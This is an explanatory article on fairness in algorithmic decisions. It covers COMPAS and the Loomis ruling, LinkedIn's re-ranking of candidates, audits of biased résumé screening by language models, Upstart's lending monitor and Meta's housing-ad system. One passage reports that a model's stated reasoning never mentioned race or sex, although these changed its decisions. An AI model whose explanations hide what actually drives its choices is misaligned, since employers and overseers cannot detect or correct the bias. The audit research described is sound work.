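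Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the idea that Black people commit more violent crime, citing research that adjusts for neighbourhood conditions and policing. Such research may help explain why rates differ. But the base rate in Chouldechova's equation is the unadjusted share of people who reoffend, so the conflict is the same whether poverty or something else causes the difference.

The dispute over COMPAS also doesn't depend on drug arrests. For the violence score, where ProPublica counted only new arrests for violent crimes, the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the recorded base rates were about 14% and 9%. The score was a weak predictor, since only about one in five of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

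### How Wisconsin's highest court treated the scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to an initial six years of confinement.

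Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret method, a score based on other people denied him an individualized sentence, and COMPAS improperly took gender into account. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court held that judges may consider the scores within certain limits, and that his score had not been decisive because other factors supported the sentencing decision.

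That safeguard is hard to enforce. The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing already included a warning that scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison, yet the judge cited them when refusing probation. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. Any judge can make that claim, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove it.

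The court also required warnings to accompany the scores. eDiscovery Daily reports that these cover, among other things, the secrecy of the method and the lack of a study checking the tool on Wisconsin's population. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court cited ProPublica's analysis among work that raised concerns about race. But Loomis had not argued that the scores were racially biased, so the court did not have to choose between equal error rates and calibration.

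### Choosing a fairness measure

Northpointe defended its scores and did not offer to equalise the error rates. In 2018 the company, by then called Equivant, disputed a study's description of COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items assess a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. This clarified how the tool worked but did not change the scores, though the company may have revised them since for other reasons.

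The mathematics shows that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, unequal error rates aren't by themselves evidence that a developer made a mistake, and a calibrated score doesn't guarantee equal burdens. People still have to decide which inequality is worse, and that depends on what a court does with the score. Someone with a false positive loses their freedom if a high score leads to detention, but if it leads to drug treatment or help finding work, someone with a false negative misses out on that help.

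In detention decisions, the best argument for calibration is that it allows one cut-off for everyone. Suppose a county equalised error rates by detaining Black defendants above a 55% risk and white defendants above 45%. It would release a Black defendant with a risk of 52% and detain a white defendant with a risk of 48%. Swapping those two decisions would prevent more crime on average without detaining more people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues for the general claim that equalising error rates reduces public safety.

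The argument for equal error rates starts with the people who would not have reoffended. With a single cut-off, a larger share of them will lose their freedom in the group with the higher base rate, and, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, they have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. A county that accepts this in order to prevent crime places the burden on them, much as John Hope Franklin bore a burden at the Cosmos Club because of the jobs other people held.

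The case for a single cut-off also depends on measuring the right outcome. If the score mainly predicts arrest for drug possession, detaining the person with the higher score may not prevent more crime, and equalising error rates based on the same arrests won't correct the records either. It would be better to predict an outcome that matters more to public safety and that arrest records measure more evenly. In the simulation by Zilka and colleagues, the gap between Black and white people with similar estimated offences was 7.1 points for a score predicting any new arrest and 4.7 points for a related score predicting a new arrest for violence.

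## Hiring tools at LinkedIn and language models that screen applicants

LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, uses a base rate as its fairness target, whereas unequal base rates were an obstacle to fairness in the COMPAS dispute. If 40% of the people who match a recruiter's search are women, LinkedIn's method gives women about 40% of the top places. Language models that screen applications have no such target. In experiments, many favour women or Black applicants by amounts that vary with the wording of the prompt.

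### How LinkedIn re-ranks candidates

Employers use LinkedIn Recruiter to search for people by skills, job title and location. A model scores the matching members by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. Sorting by score alone can result in a first page with very few women or very few men. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the step that LinkedIn added to prevent this.

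The method starts from each sex's share, p, of all the matching candidates. Among the first k results, the number of people of that sex must lie between pk rounded down and pk rounded up. The algorithm fills one place at a time:

1. If a sex is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that sex.
2. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of any sex that is still below its maximum.

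Suppose the pool is 40% women, the first page has ten places, and every man has a higher score than every woman.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women allowed so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Most women allowed so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate chosen | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Woman | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Woman |

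Sorting by score would have filled the page with men. If every woman had scored higher than every man, the page would still have had four women, in places 1, 3, 6 and 8. The scores determine which women and men appear, but have almost no effect on how many of each appear.

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018, with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half got the re-ranked results.

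| Live test (Geyik and colleagues) | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-represented sex, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the results divided by its share of the pool. A skew of −0.259 means the group has 77% of the places that would match its share of the pool. If women are 40% of the pool, they get 31 of the top 100 places instead of 40. At a skew of −0.011, a group has 99% of the places that would match its share.

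The 33% figure makes the original ranking look worse than it was. A list passes only if it meets the minimum at every rank, so the example above needs exactly two women in the first five places and two in the next five. A random shuffle of a large pool would meet this requirement only 12% of the time. The skew is better evidence, because a random shuffle of the same pool would have an average skew of about −0.09. Neither measure shows which sex was underrepresented.

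The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted both stayed within 1% of their previous levels. LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide. The stable totals suggest that re-ranking did little harm to the service, but they don't show whether women received more of the messages or got more of the jobs.

### Why the target is the pool's base rate

Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches the search as qualified. Equal opportunity then means that qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of appearing near the top, so women's and men's shares of the top results should match their base rates in the pool. If 40 women and 60 men match and there are ten places, 10% of each group should appear, or four women and six men.

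Using all LinkedIn members as the reference population would ignore qualifications, so a search for nurses would have to return the same gender mix as a search for welders. Showing equal numbers of men and women would favour whichever sex was rarer in the pool. LinkedIn also chose its rule because it is easy to explain and because many customers wanted a diverse range of candidates. The rule also means that a recruiter who has looked up the gender mix of sales staff in Anchorage will see the same mix in the search results.

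The method's weakness is that it assumes the pool is fair. Suppose 100 women and 100 men could do a job, but the recruiter searches for a job title that 60 of the men and only 40 of the women have held. Re-ranking will give women 40% of the places. It can't add the 60 women whom the search left out, and the results will look balanced to anyone who compares them with the pool.

Another objection is that the re-ranking is unfair to men. In the example, the woman in third place ranks above men with higher scores because of her sex. If the scores predict good hires equally well for both sexes, those men have lost places to weaker candidates, but if the scores reflect past bias against women, the re-ranking corrects an error. The live test can't show which is true because it didn't track candidates after they were hired.

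### LinkedIn's later policy

In 2019, LinkedIn presented representative ranking as a form of equal opportunity. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies it as "product equity", which covers design decisions meant to improve outcomes for particular groups. The paper distinguishes this from "equal AI treatment", which applies to every model by default.

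For models that rank people, the paper formally defines equal treatment as calibrated scores. It also describes equal treatment as giving equally qualified people similar scores, but that is a different condition, and the two can conflict, as they did for COMPAS. Under the formal definition, a search that returns 80 men and 20 women can be fair if women are 20% of the qualified candidates.

LinkedIn concedes that this standard may "only maintain the status quo" and could even harm under-represented groups, but calls it "a conscious choice". It argues that engineers don't know enough about each product's social setting to decide how far to favour a group. One remedy it proposes is to set aside a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to feature promising people the model has little data about. If they do well, the model learns to rank them higher.

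Equal treatment can also help women. In LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature, women went on to form more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underestimating them. LinkedIn tried several corrections that did not use sex, then decided to use it. Raising women's scores would make the predictions fairer and more accurate.

Other measures leave the decision to the recruiter. "Diversity Nudges", which Thier (2022) covered in *Corporate America is still too male*, alert recruiters when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced. Recruiters can also hide candidates' names and photos. Unlike re-ranking, a nudge can address the objection about skewed pools, because the recruiter may respond by widening the search.

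*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* found that women were still under-represented near the top of search results. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred sex mainly from first names. In searches based on real job postings, women's share of the first 25 results was nearly always below their share of the pool, but the gap was close to zero by about rank 75. Women in the top 25 or 50 were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of those ranks over the following days.

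The auditors take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts for sex. That inference is weak, because any ranking matches the pool's share of women once it includes everyone, and most of the pools with nearly complete data had fewer than 200 people. The shortfall at the top is more informative, because under the 2019 rule women could never be a full place short at any rank. LinkedIn may have changed the rule, or may apply it to a larger pool than the auditors could see with their cheaper account.

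LinkedIn now also measures race, although only about 6% of its US members have stated theirs. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses members' surnames and locations to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group, then encrypts the estimates and deletes them after use. Someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the Black average, so the system doesn't assign anyone a racial label.

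### Changing only the name on an application

Economists have long measured hiring discrimination by sending employers identical résumés under different names. The same method works well on language models because they can evaluate one application thousands of times with no memory of earlier evaluations.

Anthropic ran an early test for discrimination on its Claude 2.0 model. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as job offers, loans and parole, where "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability that Claude would answer "yes".

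Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it was less favourable to people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when only a name indicated it, and for Black people the effect of names was not statistically significant. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or telling Claude to ignore demographic details, cut the average effect to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%.

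Such instructions became less effective when prompts included details about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and included one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, gaps in interview rates were under 2 percentage points. When the prompt also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Black applicants' interview rate was 6 to 9 points higher than white applicants' in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an openly available model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

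The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants or women over men, although the gaps for sex were generally smaller. Having the commercial models reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's race or sex. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who read the explanations would not have noticed that they affected the decision.

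### Rozado's choices between two people

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two people, each described in a document. The person chosen received a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, in 12 scenarios and a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction, in the other 12. The models judged each pair twice, with the male and female labels swapped the second time.

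Across 23,983 favourable decisions, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. A model that ignored sex would pick the same document both times, choosing one woman and one man. The result implies that the label decided the outcome in at least 12.8% of pairs. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's sex but kept the names, women's share fell to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose men 51.3% of the time.

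The effects of ethnicity were much weaker. Models chose white people very slightly less often for good outcomes, and that difference disappeared when the documents included only names.

A person's position in the prompt mattered about as much as their sex. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time. If the two effects add together, a woman would be chosen about 64% of the time when listed first and about 49% when listed second. Rozado recommends repeating each comparison in random order and averaging the results.

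Rozado works at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, according to *How Fair Are AI Decisions About People?* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute. The institute is a US think tank that its own magazine, City Journal, describes as free-market. It has a stake in arguments about group preferences, and the report refers to "alleged structural disadvantages". But Rozado released the prompts and the models' answers, so others can check the work. An earlier résumé experiment appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026). Researchers with no link to the institute have also found preferences for women.

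The method's limits are a more serious concern than the study's sponsor. Rozado acknowledges that language models wrote all the documents, and real applications are messier. The tiny p-values overstate the certainty because the calculation treats thousands of decisions as independent, although many reuse the same documents. Forcing a model to choose between two people can also make a slight preference decisive. In Rozado's earlier study, the gap between the sexes nearly disappeared when models rated résumés one at a time.

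The size of the gap between women and men depends on how applicants are selected. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, a bonus of 0.23 standard deviations for women would let them win 56.4% of head-to-head choices against men, a gap of 12.8 points. If an employer instead interviewed the top 10% of all applicants, the same bonus would result in interviews for about 12% of women and 8% of men. That gap is only 4 points, but women's chances would be about 50% higher than men's.

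### How consistent the preferences are

The direction of the bias has changed since 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications.

| Study | Women compared with men | Black compared with white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*: GPT-3.5 | 1.92 points lower | 2.12 points lower |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*: models since 2024 | Higher, or no gap | 0.37 to 3.01 points higher, or no gap |
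| Karvonen and Marks: commercial models, Meta prompt | Higher, usually by less than the racial gap | 6 to 9 points higher |
| Rozado: choice between two people | 56.4% against 43.6% | No significant gap in most models |

Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit of 11 models, which also found that the models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher, often by a few percentage points.

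*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man. Yet models also recommended paying women less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for men.

The wording of the job posting can reverse the preference. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six openly available models. Postings that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white applicants. Tamkin and colleagues had also tried coded language, such as "clean-cut all-American type", but Claude 2.0 kept roughly the same preferences.

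### Where the preferences come from

Prompt order can't explain the preference for women in Rozado's experiment. Rozado swapped the gender labels while keeping the documents in the same order, so women came first in exactly half the decisions and any advantage from coming first cancelled out.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases in Meta's text, such as "people from all backgrounds", were prompting the models to favour minorities, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed all such phrases. Their main tests always included an anti-bias instruction, however, so some of the effect could be an overreaction to that instruction.

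The remaining possible cause is the models' training. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that the people who rated Claude's answers may have had unusual preferences, or that Claude may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Rozado adds other possible causes, including the mix of internet text used in training and the use of training data written by earlier models. Both studies examined only finished models, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

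The most direct evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which traces the preferences to alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. This training made models more likely to hire women and Black candidates but less likely to hire disabled ones. A deliberate fairness policy would be unlikely to penalise disabled people, so the preferences look more like a side effect than something developers intended. GPT-3.5 had also been through alignment training but favoured white men, so the result must depend on what the training contains.

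A study of Japanese résumés is also evidence against a deliberate policy. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women by similar amounts as finance managers, doctors, nurses and secretaries. A system designed to balance the genders in each occupation would have favoured men as secretaries and nurses. Telling the models to be neutral about gender made no significant difference.

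LinkedIn's re-ranking stops favouring one sex once that sex makes up a stated share of the list. The language models' preferences have no such target or limit, and an employer can't know how large they are without testing the particular prompt. These preferences also violate the principle behind OpenAI's rule that equal work should get equal marks.

### What developers have said and changed

Anthropic published its test questions and corrective prompts in 2023. It did not endorse using language models for high-stakes decisions of the kind it had tested, and said a good score on its test would not be enough to justify it. It took no side on whether to remove preferences for disadvantaged groups. Tamkin and colleagues described the corrective prompts as a "dial" that companies and governments could set for themselves.

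One of the four instructions that failed in the 2025 experiments came from that work. Marks, who is at Anthropic, and Karvonen, an independent researcher, proposed changing the model's internal calculations instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts that differ in the person's race or sex, and find the direction in its internal activity that separates the two groups.
2. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
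3. While the model reads a real application, shift its activity to the midpoint, so that the application registers as neither group.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which hiding names would not conceal. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers applied it only to openly available models. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't access its internal activity, so the developer would have to make the change.

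OpenAI's models have come to treat white and Black applicants more equally by at least one measure. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white applicants in 2023, a gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and no significant gap in 2026. The audit doesn't identify what OpenAI changed. Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to repeat the test with a real employer's prompt.

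## Credit at Upstart and housing advertisements at Meta

LinkedIn chose its own fairness target, but outsiders pressed Upstart, an online lending platform, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, to narrow gaps between demographic groups. Civil rights groups objected to how Upstart used borrowers' education, and the US Justice Department sued Meta over who saw its housing advertisements. Both companies let an outside firm check their systems. Upstart refused to give up as much accuracy as its monitor recommended, while Meta met numerical targets agreed on with the government.

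### How Upstart prices a loan

Upstart arranges personal loans that banks and investors fund. The process has four steps, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), one of four public reports by the civil rights law firm that monitored the company:

1. Upstart rules out applicants who don't meet the minimum requirements of any lender, such as a certain credit score.
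2. A machine learning model predicts how likely each remaining applicant is to default, and how likely to repay early. Early repayment matters because the lender loses the interest it expected.
3. Pricing software turns these predictions into an annual interest rate.
4. If the rate is within a lender's limits, the applicant gets an offer. If it is above the maximum of every eligible lender, Upstart declines the application.

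A small difference in predicted risk can therefore decide whether someone gets a loan at all. If no lender allows a rate above 30%, an applicant the software prices at 29% gets an expensive loan, while one it prices at 31% gets none.

The model does not use race as an input. Most of its inputs are ordinary credit records, but it also uses the applicant's level of education and area of study, and the average income of graduates from the same school.

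### The challenge over education data

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's online loan quotes. The group requested quotes on a $30,000 loan for a hypothetical 24-year-old graduate in New York, varying the college attended. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over five years than a graduate of New York University, according to the group's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*.

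Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which both the model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed. Upstart said these changes explained about half of the difference. The group disputed the timing. A test of one invented borrower can't show how Upstart treated Black applicants in general, but Upstart left the rest of the difference unexplained.

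Better evidence came from Upstart's answers to questions from Democratic senators. As Relman Colfax recounts in its first report, Upstart sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average admission test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. An applicant's rate therefore depended partly on the test scores of other students at the same school.

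The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the challenge. Upstart denied wrongdoing but stopped using test scores and began grouping schools by their graduates' income. It also separated out schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group and compared them only with each other. Suppose graduates of these schools earn $45,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A school in the first group whose graduates earn $49,500 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000.

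This adjustment removes the average difference between the two kinds of school. It may also remove some useful information if income after graduation predicts repayment. Relman Colfax did not test its effect.

Upstart accepted a monitor in December 2020. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay Relman Colfax up to $1.75 million and adopt its recommendations. In return, the two groups would not sue the company over its lending platform while the agreement lasted. The reports could not make public Upstart's score on any specific test. If Upstart broke its promises, almost the only remedy was to end the agreement, which would leave the groups free to sue.

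Upstart had another reason to cooperate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had just renewed a letter saying it did not intend to take action against the company over its model. According to the bureau, the letter required Upstart to test for gaps between groups and research fairer models.

### The gap in approvals

US law has long treated some lending practices as discriminatory even when the lender does not intend to discriminate. Under this principle, called disparate impact, a case has three steps:

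1. Does the practice put a protected group at a disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could another practice serve that need with a smaller disadvantage?

The third step concerns the *less discriminatory alternative*, which for a lender usually means another model that predicts repayment about as well but produces a smaller gap between groups.

Relman Colfax measured the gap by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 80%. The firm looked for alternatives whenever the ratio was below 90%, a stricter threshold than US employment regulators' 80% rule of thumb.

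Upstart's approval-rate ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below 90% in both early 2021 and early 2022. The public reports omit the exact figure, so readers can't tell whether it was 89% or 60%. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but the ratio was above 90%. Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search.

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. It had earlier told the federal regulator that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would, with gains of between 23% and 29% for every group it tested. Such gains can help many people without changing the ratio of Black to white approval rates. For example, if approvals rise by 25%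 for everyone, the rate might go from 40% to 50% for white applicants and from 32% to 40% for Black applicants, and the ratio would be 80% both before and after.

The ratio does not adjust for applicants' finances. If default rates differ between groups, even a well-calibrated model will usually approve the groups at different rates, as the mathematics behind the COMPAS dispute suggests. Relman Colfax therefore did not treat the gap as proof of illegal discrimination. It also declined to compare only applicants with similar credit scores, because that would assume there is no fairer way to measure credit risk.

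### Two alternative models

The monitor's team looked for alternatives by removing different combinations of inputs from the model, adjusting its settings and retraining it. For each version, they measured the approval ratios and the error in predicting default and early repayment together.

Relman Colfax discusses two of these versions in its third report, from September 2022. The error is measured in points on a scale that Upstart keeps confidential, and a higher number is worse.

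| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure withheld) | At least 90% |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual return on the loans | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts, so both alternatives would have raised its direct income. The banks and investors would have borne the expected loss. Upstart still had reason to worry, because partners who earn less than they expect may take their money elsewhere.

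The profit figures may exaggerate the loss. They assume that Upstart's model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, so any model with different predictions looks worse. But the monitor found that Upstart's model overestimated defaults.

Model 2 was about as good as Upstart's model at predicting default alone. Model 4 rejected fewer people who would have repaid, but it missed more of those who would default. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

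### Weighing accuracy against the gap

In an invented example of such a choice, a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. It earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default. For simplicity, the alternative approves everyone the current model approves, plus 40 more Black applicants, of whom 34 repay.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 500 | 500 |
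| Black applicants approved | 400 | 440 |
| Approval ratio | 80% | 88% |
| Borrowers who repay | 855 | 889 |
| Borrowers who default | 45 | 51 |
| Profit | $450,000 | $430,000 |

The alternative closes 8 of the 20 percentage points between the current ratio and equal approval rates. It costs the lender $20,000, or 4.4% of its profit, which is about $590 for each additional borrower who repays. The six additional borrowers who default end up with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record.

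Whether this is a good exchange is a value judgement, but the numbers also depend on very few people. If four of the 40 additional borrowers defaulted instead of six, the alternative would cost the lender nothing. A lender can't predict defaults among 940 borrowers that precisely, so it would struggle to know in advance whether narrowing the gap would cost it anything.

### Why Upstart and its monitor disagreed

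The dispute was about how much extra error an alternative model could have and still serve Upstart's business as well. The standard in federal guidance is whether a lender's need can "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less discriminatory way. Relman Colfax knew of no court decision that applied this standard to a comparable model.

Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into parts, training on all but one part, and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeats this until it has left out each part once. The results vary, and the monitor calculated a margin of 10 points either side of the average error, with a 68% chance that a new test would fall inside it. The monitor proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error was within that margin. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not.

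Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same loans. The results can differ sharply, as in this invented example:

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of current model | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Error of alternative | 85 | 95 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 105 |

The alternative is worse than the current model by 5 points every time, so Upstart would reject it. The monitor would accept it because 5 points is within the margin of about 7 points on the current model's average.

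Upstart's method is the better way to test whether a model is really less accurate, because some groups of loans are harder to predict than others, and comparing the models on the same loans removes that source of variation. But a real difference can be too small to matter. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had already accepted an uncertainty of 10 points when it put its own model into use.

The monitor also compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with a fairer alternative. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the training years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, after that period. This suggests that small advantages in testing may not last, but the evidence is limited because the researchers had used data from 2019 and later to choose the alternative's inputs.

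The monitor's margin is still an odd measure of how much accuracy a business can give up, because it shrinks as the amount of testing grows, while the cost of a less accurate model stays the same. Relman Colfax calculated a margin of about 5 points for the larger number of tests that Upstart normally runs. A limit on lost profit would be a more direct measure. Another option is a tolerance of 1 point. Upstart typically replaces a model only if the new one is at least that much more accurate, which suggests that it regards smaller differences as unimportant. But this tolerance would have ruled out Model 2.

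The monitor, Relman Colfax, had a strong practical objection to Upstart's position. Developers tune a model to do well on a particular measure of accuracy, so a fairer version will usually do slightly worse on it. A company that insists on no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model. In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor warned that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depended on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. It also said its approach could still reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

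The agreement required Upstart to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but Upstart declined this one and the monitorship ended in an impasse. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) notes that Upstart adopted nearly all the others. Upstart now searches for alternatives when a group's approval ratio is below 90%, but it planned to use its newest search method mainly when the ratio is below 80%, citing cost.

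Upstart also proposed a programme of lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, whom it would identify by neighbourhood. US credit law allows such programmes under certain conditions. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to work on the proposal, without judging its merits.

### How predicted interest changes an audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook can ask to reach adults in a certain city. Meta then runs an automatic auction for each available space to decide which of those people see the advertisement. An advertisement's value in the auction depends largely on the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond.

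Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click, and Meta's model predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click. The advertisement is worth 20 cents when shown to a man and 16 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advertisement is always worth 18 cents, the landlord's advertisement wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it even though they make up half the eligible audience.

Real predictions vary from person to person, so the gap is usually smaller than in this example, but an auction can still amplify a modest difference in predicted interest. Rival bids can also create a gap. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a housing advertisement may reach mostly men even when both sexes are equally interested.

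The predictions may be accurate on average, but a woman looking for a flat misses the advertisement because other women clicked less often. She also has no way of knowing she missed it, whereas someone Upstart turns down at least knows they were refused.

In June 2022, after an investigation by the federal housing department, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits when deciding who would see housing advertisements. Under the settlement, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta also stopped offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool and any targeting options that directly describe protected traits.

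These changes limited what advertisers could request, but Meta's own predictions could still skew the audience. Meta therefore agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which is meant to narrow the gap between the people an advertiser targets and those who see the advertisement (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Justice Department Finalizes Compliance Metrics for Meta's (Formerly Facebook) Target Advertising System*, 2023). Meta later extended the system to job advertisements.

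### The Variance Reduction System

Meta doesn't store users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and locations, as LinkedIn does. Suppose half the people with a user's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the user's area. The odds are then 4 to 1 that the user is Black, a probability of 80%.

Meta assigns a user to a group when the probability reaches 50%, so this user counts as Black. This cut-off makes the results less reliable, because it treats a probability of 51% the same as one of 99%. Meta also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. At Upstart, Relman Colfax used proportional weights instead of a cut-off, as LinkedIn does.

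The system then works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the mix of sexes and races in the eligible audience from a sample of users.
2. It counts how often the advertisement has appeared to each group.
3. It calculates the gap, called the variance. This is the share of appearances that would have to go to a different group for the two mixes to match. If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 38% women, the variance is 12%.
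4. It adjusts the advertisement's value in later auctions to bring the two mixes closer, then measures again.

In the landlord's case, raising the value by 15% in auctions likely to reach women would bring it from 16 cents to 18.4, enough to beat the rival. Lowering it by 15% in auctions likely to reach men would instead bring it from 20 cents to 17. The advertisement would then reach neither sex, which removes the difference between them without helping any women. A target based only on the audience's mix doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

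### Targets and results

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for how many housing advertisements must have a variance of no more than 10%, and how many no more than 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results for May to August 2024.

| Share of housing advertisements within the limit (Guidehouse) | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
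| **At least 300 appearances** | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 appearances** | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

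Meta exceeded every target by 3 to 8 percentage points, but about one in seven of the larger advertisements still had a variance above the 10% limit for race. The targets don't measure how far an advertisement is over the limit, so a variance of 11% counts the same as one of 40%.

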